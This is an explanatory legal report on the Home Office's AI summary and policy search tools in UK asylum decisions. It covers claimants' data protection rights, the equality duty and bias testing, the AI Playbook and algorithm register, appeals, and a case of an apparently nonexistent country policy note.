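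The present version has applied since 8 March 2024, and its safeguards are in the Data Protection Act 2018. The Home Office must decide whether to restrict a right case by case, separately for each right and afresh each time. It must consider the person's vulnerability and the UK's obligations under the Refugee Convention, among other circumstances. It can restrict a right only if there is a substantial risk to immigration control, that risk outweighs the risk to the person's interests, and the restriction is necessary and proportionate. It must also record its reasons and tell the person, unless telling them could prejudice immigration control.

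The regulator's guide gives an example very close to the case of a refused claimant who wants the AI summary. An asylum seeker asks for all their personal information so they can appeal. If the Home Office is not investigating the person and holds no confidential intelligence about them, it has to hand the information over, and it "must not use the exemption to frustrate a lawful appeal". Allen, Masters and Jackson cannot see how the exemption could apply to the summaries.

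The Home Office's best response relies on another example in the guide, which accepts that the department may withhold technical details of airport passport gates because people could use them to evade border control. The department has already refused to disclose the summary tool's prompt, citing cyber security and abuse of the system. It could argue that summaries would show future claimants which facts the tool picks out. This is a weak reason to withhold a single summary from the claimant it describes, because she gave her interview before the summary existed, can already get the transcript, and would learn little about the prompt from one summary.

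The exemption also could not justify the Home Office's general practice of not telling claimants about the tool, because the law requires the department to decide separately for each person whether to apply the exemption. The department has not tried to justify the practice this way.

### How one claimant could use these rights

One example is the woman who told her interviewer that the police detained her in March and later corrected the month to April. The Home Office has refused her claim, partly because her written statement gives the month as April and the caseworker thinks she told the interviewer it was March.

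The claimant first sends the Home Office an access request by email or post. The request should name the AI summary and any earlier versions of it, because an official could otherwise assume she wants only the interview record and the letters. She can also ask for any questions about her case that the caseworker typed into the policy search tool, which logs them. Those would be her personal data if they contain details about her and the department can link them to her. If she asked soon after her interview, she may need to ask again, because the caseworker may not have generated the summary by then.

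The Home Office has one month to reply to a subject access request, and can take two more if the request is complex or the claimant has made several. It can pause the deadline while it waits for proof of identity or for clarification that it reasonably needs. It only has to make a reasonable and proportionate search, so it may miss the tool's summaries if they are stored separately from the main case file.

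If the summary gives her answer as March, she can ask for a correction and cite the page of the transcript where she said April. The same time limits apply. She should keep a copy of the original and ask the Home Office to keep one too, because the error is her evidence that the caseworker may have worked from false information. The department might refuse to alter the text, arguing that it accurately records what the tool produced, and add a note instead. That would suit her, because the error would stay on record. Correcting the summary does not reverse the refusal.

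If the Home Office refuses or does not reply, she can complain to it. Since June 2026 organisations have had to acknowledge data protection complaints within 30 days. She can then go to the Information Commission. The regulator does not have to reach a final view on every complaint, as the Court of Appeal confirmed in Delo (2023). If she hears nothing about progress for three months, she can ask a tribunal to order the regulator to act on her complaint, but the tribunal cannot decide the complaint in her favour.

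A complaint could have wider effects if the regulator pursued it. According to the government's *Data (Use and Access) Act factsheet*, the regulator can now require people to attend interviews and require an organisation to commission and pay for a report to help an investigation. Such a report could come close to the independent audit that the Home Office has declined to arrange.

A claimant can also go to the county court or the High Court without waiting for the regulator. A judge can award her compensation, including for distress, and order the Home Office to comply with her rights. Court fees and the cost of a lawyer will rule this out for many claimants.

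The table shows how long each step could take if she starts on the day of the refusal and takes each later step as soon as she can. The slower times assume that the Home Office uses its full extensions but meets every deadline and never pauses the time limit.

| Step | Fastest, if each reply takes the standard time | Slowest, with full extensions |
|---|---|---|
| Reply to access request | 1 month after refusal | 3 months |
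| Reply to correction request | 2 months | 6 months |
| Home Office acknowledges complaint | 3 months | 7 months |
| Tribunal can order regulator to act | 6 months | 10 months |
| Court order | No fixed limit | No fixed limit |

A claimant in the UK ordinarily has 14 days to lodge an appeal, so she will probably have to do so before she sees the summary, but she can usually add it to her evidence later. If the hearing is a year away, there should be time for the access and correction requests even if the Home Office takes as long as the law allows. If it is six months away, the correction might arrive in the same week as the hearing. A detained claimant whose hearing is a few weeks away may not even get the access reply in time. Once a claimant has a copy of the summary, she does not need to wait for the Home Office to correct it, because her lawyer can show the judge the wrong month next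 to the page of the transcript where she said April.

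## Equality law, the AI Playbook and the algorithm register

A claimant who obtains her AI summary can correct its mistakes, but she cannot tell whether the tool makes more mistakes with people like her. Only the Home Office holds enough summaries to find out. The public sector equality duty, in section 149 of the Equality Act 2010, requires the department to consider that risk, and the government's AI rules require it to test its tools and be open about them.

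### What the equality duty requires

Under section 149, a public authority carrying out its functions must have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination, advance equality of opportunity between people who share a protected characteristic and those who do not, and foster good relations between them. The characteristics are age, disability, gender reassignment, pregnancy and maternity, race (which includes nationality and ethnic or national origins), religion or belief, sex and sexual orientation. The duty concerns how an authority reaches a decision and does not guarantee any group a particular result.

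The leading case on untested software is Bridges (2020), in which the civil liberties campaigner Ed Bridges challenged South Wales Police's use of live facial recognition to compare people in public places with a watchlist. Nobody proved that the software was biased, but the Court of Appeal held that the force had breached the equality duty because it had never tried to satisfy itself, directly or through independent checks, that the software had no unacceptable bias by race or sex. The manufacturer had kept details of its training data confidential for commercial reasons. The court found that understandable but said the force could not delegate its duty.

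The force also pointed out that an officer checked each match before anyone acted on it. The court said this did not answer the objection, since people make mistakes too. This reasoning is awkward for the Home Office, which answers most criticism of the summary tool by saying that a caseworker reads the full record.

Schedule 18 of the Act exempts the Home Office, when it exercises immigration functions, from considering the need to advance equality of opportunity in relation to age, religion or belief, nationality, or ethnic or national origins. It must still consider the need to eliminate discrimination on those grounds, which is the part of the duty most relevant to biased software. The whole duty applies to disability, sex and sexual orientation.

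Allen, Masters and Jackson also note that Schedule 3 limits people's rights under the Act in immigration cases. Among other things, it permits some discrimination by nationality or ethnic origin if legislation or a minister has authorised it. That exception fits a deliberate decision to treat one nationality differently. It would be harder to apply to a tool that summarised Eritreans' interviews less accurately than Albanians', because nobody would have authorised the difference.

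### Whose testimony a summary may serve worse

The Home Office has published no test of whether the summary tool is less accurate for some groups of claimants. The reasons to expect a difference come from research on other kinds of text and from how people give evidence in asylum interviews.

Many claimants speak through an interpreter, so the model summarises the interpreter's English. Persian, for example, has one pronoun for "he" and "she", so an interpreter for a gay Iranian man might once call his partner "she" by mistake. A caseworker reading the whole exchange would probably recognise the slip, but a summary might mention a girlfriend and lead the caseworker to doubt that the man is gay. In sexuality claims, a summary might also miss a relationship that the claimant has hidden for years and describes only indirectly, as a friendship or a shared room.

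The March opinion cites a 2024 study, *Reading Subtext* by Subbiah and colleagues, in which writers judged summaries of their own unpublished short stories. Three models, including GPT-4, wrote the summaries. Each model made factual mistakes in more than half of its summaries, and all three struggled with difficult subtext. Newer models are much better, but some accounts say the Home Office uses GPT-4. Short stories are written to be subtle, so the error rate would not apply to asylum interviews.

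Trauma can affect the order and timing of an account. A woman may first mention a rape halfway through a long interview, after the interviewer has moved on. Wan and colleagues, also cited in the opinion, found in 2024 that models summarising long texts tend to be less faithful to the middle than to the beginning and end. If the tool has that weakness, it would most harm people who disclose late. Post-traumatic stress disorder can count as a disability under the Equality Act if its effects are substantial and long-term, so this is a question of equality as well as accuracy.

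Models may also make mistakes about claimants from countries that produce few asylum claims, such as confusing two clans with similar names or missing why a particular marriage was dangerous. Models learn mainly from English text, and the opinion cites research finding that they are less accurate about cultures that this text covers poorly.

The most relevant study of bias in AI summaries comes from social care. In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (2025), Rickman took real case notes on 617 people from a London council, changed only the person's sex, and had models summarise both versions. Summaries by Google's Gemma described men's health needs more directly and played down women's, while those by Meta's Llama 3 showed no significant difference. Because results varied between models on the same notes, a department cannot learn much about its own tool from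 tests of another.

Human caseworkers can be biased too, so they are not a neutral standard for comparison. An essay in Verfassungsblog's debate on algorithmic fairness for asylum seekers cites research showing that officials' assumptions about memory, religion and sexual orientation affect whom they believe. It accepts that AI support might make decisions less arbitrary, but warns that a model trained on past decisions could repeat their biases. The summary tool does not predict decisions, so it is less likely to copy past refusals, but it could still omit details that an unprejudiced caseworker would have noticed.

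Speech recognition could add another source of unequal errors. The March opinion says the Home Office is gradually introducing technology to transcribe interviews, and cites American research that found voice recognition less accurate for some racial groups. But Norris told Parliament in April 2026 that the department was not using AI to transcribe asylum interviews. If that changes, the errors will appear in the interview record, which claimants can at least see and correct.

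### What the Home Office has tested

For the policy search tool, the Home Office compared decisions made with and without it and found no difference in its effect by nationality or reason for claiming asylum. The summary tool's pilot was too small to test every characteristic, and the department said at the time that it would need to keep monitoring. Allen, Masters and Jackson call it "unacceptable" to roll out the tools after bias testing that the department knew was insufficient.

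The search tool's result is reassuring only about very large effects, because the pilot covered just 270 cases with the tool and 214 without it. A nationality that made up a tenth of each group would have had about 27 cases with the tool and 21 without it. If roughly half of such claims normally succeed, the success rates in the two groups would have to differ by nearly 30 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant. The comparison would show almost nothing about rarer nationalities.

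Both pilots also looked for bias in the caseworkers' decisions rather than in the text the tools wrote. In the summary tool's pilot, specialists had already withdrawn the faulty summaries. If more of those had come from, say, torture survivors' interviews, this would not have been visible in the decisions, but it would have been in a list of the withdrawn summaries.

The Home Office could learn more by comparing relevance scores for the 203 summaries in the live sample by sex, language and type of claim. But the groups would be too small to reliably detect a difference between failure rates of 20% and 30%, which would require specialists to mark about 290 summaries from each of two groups. Specialists could also use Rickman's method, which needs no live cases, by changing the claimant's sex or nationality in practice transcripts and comparing the summaries. This would not show how the tool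 handles a halting account of torture. To test that, they would need transcripts from real survivors or realistic imitations.

In a February 2026 freedom of information reply to the Open Rights Group, the Home Office said that the data used to train the tools was "proprietary information of the organisations who created them". Not knowing the training data matters less here than it did for the police in Bridges, because the department can test a summary against its transcript without knowing how OpenAI trained the model. But it can't rely on OpenAI to have done that testing, or on Methods Analytics, which the Open Rights Group's January paper says helped develop the tools.

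On these facts, the Home Office is in a better position than South Wales Police. It checked for unequal effects, though not very thoroughly, and admitted that the summary tool needed more work. A court would have to decide whether the department did enough, and whether it did the monitoring it had said was necessary. Bot Mutiny reports that a Home Office spokesperson told WIRED in October that the department regularly monitors the tools' performance. The department has published no results by group.

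OpenAI told WIRED that it will retire GPT-4 in January 2027. If the tools still run on that model, the Home Office will have to replace it and repeat any testing, because a bias test of the old model would reveal little about bias in the new one.

### The unpublished equality assessments

Departments usually show that they have met the duty by completing an equality impact assessment. Norris told Parliament on 13 April 2026 that the Home Office had completed one for each tool before the pilots, and a week later he called them "comprehensive". The department planned to publish an updated version once both tools were in use. According to Illingworth, the assessments were still unpublished on 23 October, almost six months after the summary tool went live.

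The law does not require the department to publish an assessment, or even to produce a document with that title. The timing of the update is a more serious problem. On 20 April, Tapp said that the department was still updating both assessments after the pilots. By then, every caseworker had had access to the search tool for nine months, and the summary tool went live a week later. In Bridges, the Court of Appeal said the duty helps to reassure people that officials considered their interests before a policy took effect. An assessment written before the pilots could not have taken account of their findings.

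The Home Office could reply that the duty is continuing, so updating an assessment is good practice and not an admission that the earlier version was inadequate. Officials may also have considered the pilots' equality findings in other papers when they approved the rollouts, and any such papers would be good evidence. Courts do look closely at equality assessments. The March opinion cites TG (2025), in which the Home Office breached the duty over asylum accommodation because its assessment was inadequate.

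Allen, Masters and Jackson say that, without a published assessment, they "cannot be satisfied" that the Home Office has complied with the duty over the AI tools. They do not say that it has breached the duty. Alsherif and Deen go a little further and say the Home Office cannot demonstrate compliance without publishing an assessment. However, it could do so in court by producing the unpublished version.

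### What the AI Playbook asks for

The UK has no statute on AI. The EU has one but has postponed some of its obligations. Johari (2026), writing on the Refugee Law Initiative's blog, argues that despite the delay, the ban on returning people to danger imposes its own procedural standards on asylum authorities that use AI. The UK's nearest equivalent to the EU statute is the AI Playbook, which the Government Digital Service published on 10 February 2025 after consulting other departments, including the Home Office. The table sets out the five of its ten principles that matter most here, with the findings of the March opinion and what has come out since.

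| Playbook principle | What it asks of departments | March opinion's finding | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Know AI's limits | Identify the risks and use objective measures of accuracy | No measured error rate for the search tool, and no stated benchmark for either tool | 22% of the live sample failed first review; still no published rate for the search tool |
| 4. Meaningful human control | Have people validate high-risk decisions that AI influences | No adequate safeguards to make caseworkers consider the full source | Norris said they must read all the evidence; no published proof that they do |
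| 6. The right tool | Consider simpler technology | No public sign that the Home Office considered alternatives | No published comparison |
| 7. Openness | Engage with civil society and tell the public where AI is in use | No known engagement; assessments and prompt unpublished | Redacted data protection assessments released; equality assessments still unpublished |
| 10. Assurance | Test fully before release and check the live tool regularly | Too little bias testing, and no information since the pilots | Spot checks of summaries; testing of the search tool had ended by August |

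Several of these findings concern only what the Home Office has published, and it may have compared the tools with simpler options without publishing the results. The alternatives in the opinion also have drawbacks. The three lawyers ask why caseworkers cannot use the "find" function on country policy notes, but a search for "torture" would miss a paragraph that describes beatings in custody without using that word. They also suggest using AI only to pick out claims that are clearly strong. That would keep AI summaries out of difficult cases, but it would raise the equality question more directly, because the software would be sorting people, probably partly by nationality.

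The criticism about benchmarks is harder to answer because the Home Office has published no failure rate at which it would withdraw the tool. The marking form's pass mark applies to each summary separately. When an MP asked about benchmarking, Norris pointed to the pilots' comparison groups, which measured the time saved but do not show how many faulty summaries would be acceptable.

Evidence about training is also inconsistent. Norris said all caseworkers had received "comprehensive training" on the search tool before its rollout. According to Alsherif and Deen, the training the minister cited was a generic package called "AI for all", with no detail about its length or content.

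The Home Office follows the Playbook's important rule that services affecting a person's legal rights must use AI only to support a human decision-maker, and nobody has shown that its tools do more than that. It conflicts with the Playbook most clearly over what it tells claimants. The Playbook says that for people to be able to contest an AI system, departments "must ensure that they are aware of the presence of the AI system". Norris told Parliament that the Home Office gives asylum claimants no details of its processes or tools, and that introducing AI had not changed this.

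### Whether the rules came too late

Alsherif and Deen report that the Home Office confirmed, in answer to a parliamentary question from April 2026, that it had not followed the Playbook's principles, and that it referred to the pilots in its explanation. According to the Electronic Immigration Network, the pilots ended in December 2024, before the Playbook existed, so the explanation is fair for the pilots.

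The search tool went to all caseworkers about five months after the AI Playbook came out, and the summary tool more than 14 months after. The Playbook covers the whole life of a system, including checks on live tools, so it applied to both rollouts regardless of when development started. The Playbook's predecessor, the *Generative AI Framework for HMG* of January 2024, applied to the pilots. Its ten principles were very similar and included meaningful human control, choosing the right tool and having the right assurance in place.

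### The algorithm register

The algorithm register is a public list on which government bodies explain how and why they use algorithmic tools, in a standard format called the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. In February 2024 the government announced that it was making the standard mandatory for all departments, and the Playbook repeats that central departments must use it for tools in their decision-making. Some arm's-length bodies must use it too. The requirement has exemptions, and other public bodies can register tools voluntarily.

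According to Illingworth, the Home Office has one entry in the register, for a tool that sorts visitor visa applications by likely complexity. The courts service, the prosecution service and the schools inspectorate have all registered tools that summarise documents, so the register evidently covers such tools. In December 2025 the Home Office refused a freedom of information request that asked, among other things, whether it would register the two asylum tools. It said that answering the whole request would be too onerous.

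The Home Office has since given a reason for the missing entries. Illingworth quotes it as saying that development began before the standard became mandatory, and that records "are being completed retrospectively". The claim about development may be true, since the pilots began three months after the announcement and the department must have started building the summary tool some time before the pilots. But the requirement applies to tools that departments use, and caseworkers have used both tools since it took effect. By late October 2026 the search tool had been in general use for 15 months without an entry. The reply also weakens any later claim that the tools are exempt, because the department would have no reason to complete records for exempt tools.

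On 27 October, Bot Mutiny relayed WIRED's report that neither tool was on the list. That is the latest published account, so either tool could have been added in November or December.

Other government bodies have also left AI systems off the official register, according to the Public Law Project, a legal charity that keeps its own register of automated government systems. Caroline Selman, who works for the charity, told WIRED that her team had counted 11 unregistered high-risk AI systems in government use, including both asylum tools. "High-risk" is the charity's own description, and the count covers only the systems it found.

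A claimant's lawyer could learn from a register entry that the tool exists, and then ask for the summary. Sara Alsherif of the Open Rights Group told WIRED that few migrant organisations or legal practitioners know about either tool. The entry would not show whether a caseworker had used the tool in a particular claimant's case.

### When breaking published policy is unlawful

A public body can act unlawfully by departing from government guidance without a good reason, even though the guidance is not legislation. In Lumba (2011), the Home Office's published policy favoured releasing foreign prisoners at the end of their sentences, but officials secretly applied a near-blanket rule of detaining them. The Supreme Court held the detention unlawful and said that people need to know the policy officials will actually apply, so that they can make their case under it. The claimants received only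 nominal damages, because the Home Office could lawfully have detained them anyway.

In Mandalia, the student visa case, the court applied the duty to follow published policy to a much smaller matter. A student had sent bank statements covering 22 days instead of the required 28. The Home Office had instructed caseworkers to ask for missing documents in such cases, but the caseworker refused the visa without asking. The instruction was specific, it concerned individual applications, and following it might have changed the result.

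Much of the Playbook is general. For example, "You know what AI is and what its limitations are" contains no instruction for a caseworker, and a court would struggle to say exactly when a department had broken it. The Playbook also advises every department on every kind of AI, from chatbots to fraud detection. Allen, Masters and Jackson think it unlikely that the duty to follow policy covers the Playbook "as a whole", but say the duty would certainly arise if the Home Office issued its own policy on AI in asylum decisions.

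Open Rights Group's October report omits this qualification. It says the opinion concluded that the failure to follow the Playbook and domestic and international rules is "likely to be unlawful". The opinion applies that phrase to not telling claimants that AI is in use. It concludes that the Home Office either is not following the Playbook or may not be, which is a finding about good practice.

The words "as a whole" leave room for a narrower argument based on the passages that are specific and mandatory. The best example is the requirement to register tools, which names the departments that must comply. A court could easily check whether they had. The Home Office would need a good reason for the delay, and an unfinished form is a poor one after 15 months. Even so, a successful challenge would probably lead to an entry on the register without overturning any refusals, since registration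 has no obvious effect on whether a particular claim succeeds.

Lumba may be more useful for challenging any unpublished instructions. If an internal operating procedure told caseworkers when they could rely on a summary, a claimant could argue that she needed to know about the procedure to present her case properly.

The Playbook does not bind the Home Office directly, but it can also support other legal arguments. Allen, Masters and Jackson use it as evidence of what reasonable enquiries and fair procedure require when a department adopts AI. The Playbook warns that a tool's transparency "may well be key" to showing that a procedure was fair. A judge deciding whether the Home Office tested its tools adequately would have little other official guidance to compare its conduct with, and the department helped to write the Playbook.

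## What an appeal can and cannot put right

A refused claimant can win asylum on appeal without winning any of these arguments about guidance, equality or data. A judge of the First-tier Tribunal decides whether she needs protection, and can do so without deciding whether the Home Office used its AI tools lawfully. This makes an appeal the best remedy for most claimants, but it also means that a successful appeal may reveal nothing about the tools.

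### Who can appeal and what the judge decides

People can appeal under section 82 of the Nationality, Immigration and Asylum Act 2002 when the Home Office refuses their protection or human rights claim. A claimant in the UK ordinarily has 14 days to appeal from the date the Home Office sends the decision, though a judge can accept a late appeal.

Under section 84 of the Nationality, Immigration and Asylum Act 2002, an appellant must show that removing her would breach the Refugee Convention, the UK's duties to people eligible for humanitarian protection, or her human rights. Appellants could once also argue that a decision was "not in accordance with the law", but the Immigration Act 2014 abolished that ground. A claimant who proves that the caseworker never opened her interview record must therefore still persuade the judge that she would be in danger if removed.

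The judge assesses the danger to the claimant as it stands on the day of the hearing, a principle the Court of Appeal established in Ravichandran (1996). Section 85 allows the judge to consider anything relevant to the substance of the decision, including new evidence and events since the refusal, such as a medical report or a change of government in the claimant's country. The judge applies the same two standards of proof as the caseworker.

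The exception is what the Act calls a "new matter", a separate basis for staying in the UK that the Home Office has not yet considered. The Upper Tribunal confirmed in *Hydar* (2021) that neither tribunal can consider a new matter unless the Home Secretary consents. More evidence for an existing claim does not normally count as a new matter, so a claimant who fears the police can tell the judge about another arrest. A claimant's position is less secure if a summary left out a whole part of the claim, such as a man's fear of persecution as a gay man when the rest of his interview was about politics. The Home Office could say that it had never considered this fear. His lawyer would reply that he raised it at interview, and that the department cannot rely on its own failure to read the answer.

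### How an appeal corrects an error that nobody has found

The tribunal's rules require the Home Office to supply the refusal letter, the interview record and any unpublished document that the letter mentions or the department relies on. The claimant adds a witness statement and other evidence. At the hearing, a Home Office representative usually questions the claimant, and the judge then makes new findings.

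The AI summary ordinarily plays no part in the appeal. Suppose the summary left out a claimant's detention, and the caseworker refused her claim because nothing serious seemed to have happened to her. Her lawyer takes a new statement, in which she describes the detention because it is the reason she fled. The judge believes her and allows the appeal. Nobody at the hearing needs to know that the Home Office has a summary tool or that it made a mistake.

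An appeal can correct mistakes by the policy search tool, just as it corrects human oversights. If the tool's answer left out a paragraph about prison conditions, either side can put the full country policy note before the judge.

### An invented example: the second arrest

In an invented case, a teacher tells his interviewer that police arrested him in March for handing out a banned party's leaflets and released him the next day. Near the end, at question 142, the interviewer asks why he left the country in July. He answers that the police came back in June, held him for four days and beat him.

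The summary tool leaves out that answer. The teacher's lawyer later submits a written statement describing both arrests. In the refusal letter, the caseworker writes that the teacher described one arrest at interview and two in his statement, and that this inconsistency damages his credibility. The caseworker adds that the police can have had little interest in the teacher, because he lived at home for four months after the only arrest he had mentioned at interview.

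| Document | Does the lawyer have it? | Does the judge normally get it? | Does it mention the June arrest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview record | Yes | Yes | Yes, at question 142 |
| Audio recording, if there is one | Yes, or on request | Only if one side relies on it | Yes |
| Written statement | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Refusal letter | Yes | Yes | Only as an inconsistency |
| AI summary | Only if the Home Office discloses it | No | No |

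The lawyer reads the record, finds question 142 and lodges the appeal. She can see that the caseworker made a mistake but not why, since a tired official could have missed the same answer. She can request the summary under data protection law and also ask the Home Office to disclose it in the appeal. If the department refuses, she can ask the judge to order disclosure. She would argue that the caseworker attributed to her client an account that does not match the record, and so probably relied on something else.

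That is a specific reason for disclosure, and Nimo, the ruling against automatic disclosure of interviewers' comments, leaves room for such reasons. But the Home Office can sensibly reply that the judge doesn't need the summary, because the judge already has the record and will make new findings. This reply becomes more convincing the more obvious the mistake is from the record. The teacher could win his appeal on question 142 without anyone learning whether the tool caused the error.

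His lawyer's main argument is that he described two arrests both times, so the inconsistency does not exist. The June arrest also explains why he left in July and suggests that the police were still interested in him. A doctor's report on his injuries would help.

The Home Office might then withdraw the refusal, which normally ends the appeal and leads to a new decision. That decision could be a grant of asylum or a second refusal with better reasons. If the appeal continues, the department's representative can drop the false inconsistency and ask the fairer question of why the teacher did not mention the worse arrest until question 142. He may have a good answer, such as that the interviewer had asked only about the leaflets. The judge could still find the late disclosure suspicious, despite the caseworker's mistake.

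The teacher wins if the judge accepts that the June arrest probably happened and that he is reasonably likely to face persecution. The Home Office then normally grants him protection unless it appeals. The judge can criticise the refusal letter and, if the department behaved unreasonably in the appeal, order it to pay costs. But the judge cannot order the Home Office to stop using the tool, check other claimants' summaries or compensate the teacher for the months he waited.

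The case could go much worse without a lawyer. Reading the letter a year after his interview, the teacher might assume that the caseworker was right and that he had forgotten to mention the June arrest. If he told the judge that he had been too frightened to bring it up, the Home Office's representative could point to question 142, where he did mention it. He would then have given a false explanation for an inconsistency that never existed, and the judge would have a real reason to doubt him.

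### When the judge repeats the mistake

A judge with the full record can still miss what the caseworker missed. The hearing usually focuses on the reasons in the refusal letter, because those are what the claimant responds to. If the letter omits an arrest and the claimant doesn't mention it either, the judge may treat it as unimportant. In Lata (2023), the Upper Tribunal said the parties must identify the main issues in dispute. A judge does not generally make a legal error by failing to deal with a point that nobody raised, unless it is obvious.

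A finding that a claimant is not credible can also decide an appeal before the judge considers the risk they face. Solicitors Journal's *AM and another v Secretary of State for the Home Department* describes an Iraqi woman who feared violence from a cousin with political connections. The Home Office refused her claim in July 2023. In September 2024 the First-tier Tribunal dismissed her appeal, mainly because it thought she had damaged her credibility by not claiming asylum in France. She had to go to the Court of Appeal to have errors in that reasoning corrected. The Home Office refused her claim before it first piloted either AI tool, so the case illustrates only how much can depend on one credibility point.

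Appeals beyond the First-tier Tribunal are narrower. The Upper Tribunal can correct errors of law, but it does not intervene merely because it would have believed the claimant. If she loses and later makes another claim, the next judge starts from the first judge's findings, under the tribunal's ruling in Devaseelan (2002). New evidence can displace those findings, and an AI summary disclosed after the first hearing might help. Unless that happens, a mistake that began in the summary could carry over into the next claim as a judge's finding of fact.

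### The country policy note that could not be found

In a July 2026 case, a judge repeated a Home Office error, although nobody has proved that AI caused it. *Une Marocaine demande l'asile, Londres lui oppose un rapport fantôme* (Betty de G., 2026), an article on the news site Bladi.net, describes the ruling, drawing on a report in the Guardian.

A Moroccan woman claimed asylum in the UK with her child. She said she had fled rape, serious violence and a forced marriage that began when she was a minor. She feared that her husband, whom she described as a powerful convicted criminal, would kill her. The Home Office refused the claim, citing a July 2021 country policy note on Morocco as evidence that she could return safely. The first judge relied on the same note and dismissed her appeal.

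The note was not in the public archives, and the Home Office's specialist country information unit could not confirm that it existed. In a decision on 14 July, the Upper Tribunal judge concluded that it had apparently never existed. He compared its use to that of false evidence and found a procedural irregularity. He also thought the refusal letter had features consistent with AI use, so the reference might be a hallucination, but said this remained unproven.

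The Home Office eventually produced a different, internal note on Morocco, which it had never given to the tribunal. That note did not conclude that Morocco was safe for a woman in her situation. An official could therefore have cited the wrong document by mistake, but that would not explain why the refusal treated the note as evidence of safety. The ruling did not end the claim by the woman and her child, which was still continuing at the end of July.

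Neither the summary tool nor the policy search tool was shown to be involved. The summary tool is an unlikely source of the error because it works from interview transcripts. The search tool is a more likely source, but the timing makes it doubtful. The case had already been through one appeal and reached the Upper Tribunal by July 2026. Asylum appeals take more than a year on average, so the refusal probably came before July 2025, when the search tool became available to all caseworkers. A caseworker could also have used ChatGPT directly, as inspectors found some had done against the rules. The Open Rights Group's social media post about a "hallucinated" document that led to a refusal probably refers to this case. If so, the group stated as fact something that the judge only suspected.

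The case is still the best available warning against relying on appeals to catch errors. According to the Home Office's *CPIN Purpose methodology and use*, the department publishes its country policy notes on the government website, where judges and claimants can read them. Anyone who looked for the July 2021 note could have seen that it was missing, but the claim was refused and an appeal dismissed before the problem was discovered.

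Judges may be getting better at spotting invented references. The barrister Matthew Lee's count of suspected and confirmed UK cases involving AI hallucinations or false citations rose from 76 in early September 2026 to 100 by late October. An omitted arrest is harder to spot than a citation to a document that doesn't exist, because there is no reference for a judge to look up.

### The cost of waiting

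Claimants who win their appeals still lose the time they spent waiting. Asylum and protection appeals took a mean of 67 weeks in January to March 2026, according to official figures in *The Immigration and Asylum Bill (interim report)* from the IMA, the watchdog for EU citizens' rights in the UK. Right to Remain's *What we know so far about the new 24-week timetable* reports more than 80,000 open asylum and protection appeals, involving about 105,000 people, up from about 42,000 appeals at the end of 2024.

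Some cases take far longer. In September 2026 a judge in Newport heard the appeal of a woman who said that her father had forced her to marry to settle a debt. According to Solicitors Journal's *PBA v Home Secretary*, the case went back to July 2023 and had already had two final hearings that did not resolve it. The tribunal had ordered the Home Office to pay costs for the delays. The judge criticised both sides for submitting disorganised documents and dismissed the appeal because he did not find the woman credible. Nothing suggests that AI was involved, but a disorganised file makes it harder to find an answer that an AI summary left out.

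The government has tried to speed up newer appeals. The tribunal must decide appeals lodged since 12 August 2026 by people receiving asylum support, and by some people facing deportation, within 24 weeks unless that is not reasonably practicable. In *What is Next for the Immigration Tribunal?*, the barrister Jack Dingley explains that the tribunal now sets a hearing date as soon as it receives one of these appeals. Previously it waited until both sides had filed their documents and the Home Office had reviewed the case.

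A hearing within six months would be a clear improvement for the teacher in the invented example, because question 142 is already in the record. Someone who needs a medical report or the AI summary could struggle to get it in time. Dingley reports long waits for medical and country experts, and advises lawyers to request more time early, with supporting evidence. He also expects the tribunal to give the new cases priority, which would leave claimants outside the scheme waiting longer.

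Legal aid covers asylum appeals for people who pass tests of their finances and their chances of success, but they still have to find a lawyer with time to take the case. ILPA (2026), the association of immigration lawyers, says that a growing proportion of appellants have no lawyer and will struggle to gather evidence within the new timetable. Appellants without a lawyer are also the least likely to notice that a refusal letter misdescribes a 50-page interview.

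### Why appeal success rates cannot show the effect of AI

Judges have allowed roughly half of the asylum appeals they decided in recent years. The rate was about the same before either tool was in general use, so the tools cannot explain it.

A change in the latest figures would also reveal little yet about the tools' effects. If an appeal took the 67-week average, a claimant refused on 27 April 2026, the day the summary tool went live, would wait until August 2027 for a decision. For the policy search tool, an appeal against a refusal from August 2025 would be decided in about mid-November 2026 at the same average. The first appeals under the 24-week limit are due for decision by late January 2027. Some appeals finish much sooner than average, but most of those decided so far must have been against refusals made before the summary tool was in general use.

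Even after those cases are decided, the success rate will reflect many things besides the tools. Judges see evidence that the caseworker never had, and conditions in the claimant's country can improve or worsen during the wait. The mix of nationalities and the share of appellants with lawyers also change. The Home Office can withdraw weak refusals before a hearing, which removes them from the figures. The success rate alone would therefore not show whether the tools are safe or cause bad decisions.

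According to the Ministry of Justice's *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly*, the immigration and asylum chamber completed 33% more cases in October to December 2025 than in the same months of 2024. If the tribunal achieved this increase by clearing particular kinds of case first, that alone will change the success rate.

For a useful comparison, the Home Office would have to record whether the caseworker opened the AI summary in each claim. Researchers could then compare appeals by claimants of the same nationality, refused in the same period, according to whether the summary was opened. They would need about 1,600 decided appeals in each group to reliably detect a difference between success rates of 45% and 50%. The tribunal has more than enough cases for that. The harder problem is that caseworkers choose when to use the tool and may use it for the longest and most complicated interviews.

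### Claims with no appeal

Some refused claimants never reach a judge of the First-tier Tribunal. Under section 94 of the 2002 Act, the Home Office can certify a claim as "clearly unfounded", meaning so weak that no judge could properly allow it. Claimants could once appeal against these refusals from abroad, but for claims made since 28 June 2022 they have no right of appeal and have to seek judicial review instead.

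An omission in a summary could do the most damage here. A second arrest may make a hopeless claim arguable, and an arguable claim cannot be certified. For claimants from listed countries, including Albania and India, the law requires the Home Office to certify the claim unless it is satisfied that the claim is not clearly unfounded. A caseworker handling one of these claims starts from the assumption that it will fail, so the unread answer at question 142 matters even more.

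The Home Office would answer that caseworkers must read the whole record before they certify a case. It could make that answer more convincing by having a second official compare the summary with the record in every case it proposes to certify. This would cost much less than checking every summary, and it would protect the people an appeal cannot help.

### What the Immigration and Asylum Bill would change

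The government plans to replace the First-tier Tribunal for most of these appeals. Its Immigration and Asylum Bill, published on 30 June 2026, would create an Independent Immigration Appeals Authority. The Bill reached the House of Lords from the Commons on 18 November, according to the Home Office's *Immigration and Asylum Bill Explanatory Notes* (2026), and was still in the Lords on 27 November, according to UK Parliament's page for the Bill, *Immigration and Asylum Bill* (2026). Dingley reports that the authority intends to start hearing appeals by the end of 2027, so claimants refused today still appeal to the tribunal.

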